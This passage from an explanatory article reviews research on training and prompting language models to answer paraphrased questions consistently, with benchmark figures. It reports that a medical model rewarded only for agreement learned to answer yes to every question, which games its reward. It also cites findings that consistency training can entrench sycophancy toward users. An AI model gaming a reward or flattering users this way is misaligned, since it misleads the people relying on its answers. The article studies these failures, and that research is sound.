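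### Training models to check a paraphrase

A test can find a wording that a model gets wrong, but developers then have to change the model or how it answers. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and confirm that the same option was still correct.

The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote one paraphrase of every question. Choi gave the original and both paraphrases to Llama 3.1 8B, with the options in eight different orders, and called a wording "perfectly correct" if the model answered correctly in all eight. The final set contains the 10,274 questions for which one or two of the three wordings were perfectly correct.

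Choi's measure of consistency, XParaCon, starts with a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question. The standard deviation of the three figures shows how far apart they are. The score is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation over all questions).

An average spread of 25 percentage points gives a score of 2, and each halving of the spread adds 1. The table converts the scores back into percentage points, so lower numbers mean a more consistent model.

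| Model and subject | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
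| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The spread fell and accuracy rose in four of the six cases. The other two were in mathematics, where Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, and Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

Llama's gains probably look larger than they are. Choi chose the questions because Llama was inconsistent on them, so almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent. Mistral and Qwen didn't have this advantage, and their gains were smaller. Choi also gave the trained models a new prompt that asked for a paraphrase, but gave the untrained ones an ordinary prompt. The new prompt may account for some of the improvement.

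The consistency score can mislead because it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Before training, Mistral got about a third of the mathematics questions right and Llama about three-quarters, yet Mistral had the better consistency score.

### When training rewards agreement

Developers can also train a model directly to give matching answers to paraphrased questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tried this in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* with MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions ask about fluid around the lungs.

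At first they trained the model only to make its probabilities of yes and no match across paraphrases. The model learned to say yes to every question. Its answers no longer depended on the wording, but they didn't depend on the X-ray either, and its accuracy fell to the level of chance. The researchers then added a second term to the loss:

L = L_consistency + λ L_accuracy.

The first term grows as the answers to two paraphrases move apart, the second grows as the answers become less accurate, and λ sets how much accuracy counts. With both terms, the share of answers that changed under paraphrase fell from 14.6 to 4.4 per cent (from about 23 to 7 of 158 questions). Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 per cent. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a test of this size could also have missed a real loss of several points. On a second set of 250 images, changed answers fell from 13.6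 to 7.8 per cent and accuracy rose by 3 points.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has the same weakness. Suppose a model answers two paraphrases of a question and gets one point for each right answer, plus a bonus point if the answers agree. Making the same mistake on both then scores one point, the same as getting only one right. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), which studies models that reason about pictures and text, solves this by giving the bonus only when both answers are right.

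That solution needs known answers, which many everyday questions lack. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a method that can work without them. It rewards a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question, and developers can add a reward for accuracy where they know the answer. Without that addition, the method could also reward a model for giving the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

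*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead compares how much information two answers contain, calculated from the probabilities of their words. The answers "you have 14 days" and "you have 28 days" could count as consistent by that measure.

### Does the training carry over, and what does it cost?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such training in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. Developers usually reward each answer separately, so a model can do well in training while contradicting itself from one prompt to the next. Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of related answers, with 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one, and adding this score to the ordinary training objective. They argue that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing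 the right answer, so LLMs could do much of the judging.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for giving the same answer when a problem is presented differently adds anything to rewarding correct answers. A model with 9 billion parameters was trained on logic problems both ways. Adding the agreement reward changed the share of answers that stayed the same by no more than the 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points that came from repeating the training with a different random starting point. At least for this model, rewarding correct answers alone did about as much for consistency as rewarding both.

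The benefits may also fail to reach situations outside the training examples. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studied models that decide whether a case breaks any of several rules. Models trained on examples of consistent reasoning tended to do poorly on new scenarios, so the study switched to reinforcement learning. It looked at consistency between rules, so the result may not hold for paraphrases.

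Consistency training can also reinforce a flaw. Africa and Mani found that it can increase sycophancy in models that researchers build to study such flaws (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026, cited by Pres and colleagues). This may be because a model that already agrees with the user for most wordings of a question can become more consistent by agreeing for the rest.

Choi's models, the X-ray model and the logic model all had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and leading chatbots probably have many more. No company appears to have published a comparable experiment on its strongest models, so it isn't known how much accuracy those models would lose from consistency training.

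### Asking the model to paraphrase first

Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. They told each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one answer. They also told it to admit when it didn't know the answer. The table gives the results on a sample of SimpleQA questions, in per cent.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Declined, before | Declined, after |
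|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 51.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 18.4 | 25.5 | 18.9 | 53.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 5.8 | 39.2 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 95.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 21.8 | 97.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 | 4.0 | 48.3 | 76.3 | 49.0 | 19.7 |

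The researchers conclude that paraphrasing improved performance for six of the seven models, because their share of right answers rose. But their share of wrong answers also rose, because they less often declined to answer. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose by 3.1 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 28.7, or about nine new wrong answers for each new right one.

GPT-4.1 is the exception among the six, with a small but real improvement. Its right answers rose by 2.4 points, with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o, which seemed to get worse, became more cautious. When it did answer, it was right 49 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent.

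The change in GPT-3.5 could easily increase overtrust, because a user can mistake a wrong answer for a right one but will notice a refusal. Suppose a user recognises half of the wrong answers and takes the rest to be right. To that user, GPT-3.5 would seem to succeed on 29 per cent of questions before the change and 46 per cent after it, a rise of 17 points, when its real success rate rose by 3 points.

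The results also don't show whether paraphrasing makes a model more consistent. To test that, the researchers would need to start from several wordings of each question and check whether the final answers agreed. A service could instead put each paraphrase to the model separately and decline to answer if the replies conflicted. That would cost more to run and would miss any error the model made in every wording, but users would see a refusal instead of an answer that depended on the wording.

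### Should developers make models easier to predict?

Vafa and colleagues suggest that developers could instead try to make a model's successes match what people expect after seeing some of its answers, either by changing the model or by designing interfaces that show where it does well. To measure progress, developers could show people a few answers, ask them to predict how the model will do on other questions, and count how often those predictions are right.

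Predictability can be worth more than extra accuracy. Suppose Model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its users can tell which 80, so they rely only on those. Model B answers 88 correctly, but its users can't tell which, so they rely on all 100 answers. Model B's users get 8 more right answers than Model A's, but they also rely on 12 wrong ones. Model A is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

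Another model can make the forecast instead of the user or the model that answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one LLM on the past results of many others. It was better at predicting which answers would be correct than much larger models' own stated confidence, and better than models trained to predict only themselves. A service could use such a forecast to decide when to answer and when to refer the user to a person.

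The main objection is that developers could make failures predictable by removing useful but irregular abilities. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If the developer made it refuse all calculus, users would know what to expect, but they would lose 100 right answers to avoid 100 wrong ones. Teaching the model the missing subject would be better, though developers can't always do that.

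Pres and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and that training for consistency may discourage a model from trying unusual approaches that could lead it to better ones.

Uneven abilities are most useful where people can easily check the results. If a computer can check each proof in seconds, a model that finds a valid one in one attempt out of twenty is valuable. A model that gives good advice about headaches for most wordings of a question is much riskier, because the person asking usually can't tell whether the advice is good. Developers could therefore demand more consistency from a medical service than from a research tool, even if both use the same model. A general chatbot would have to classify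 each request first, and the user's wording could affect that step too.
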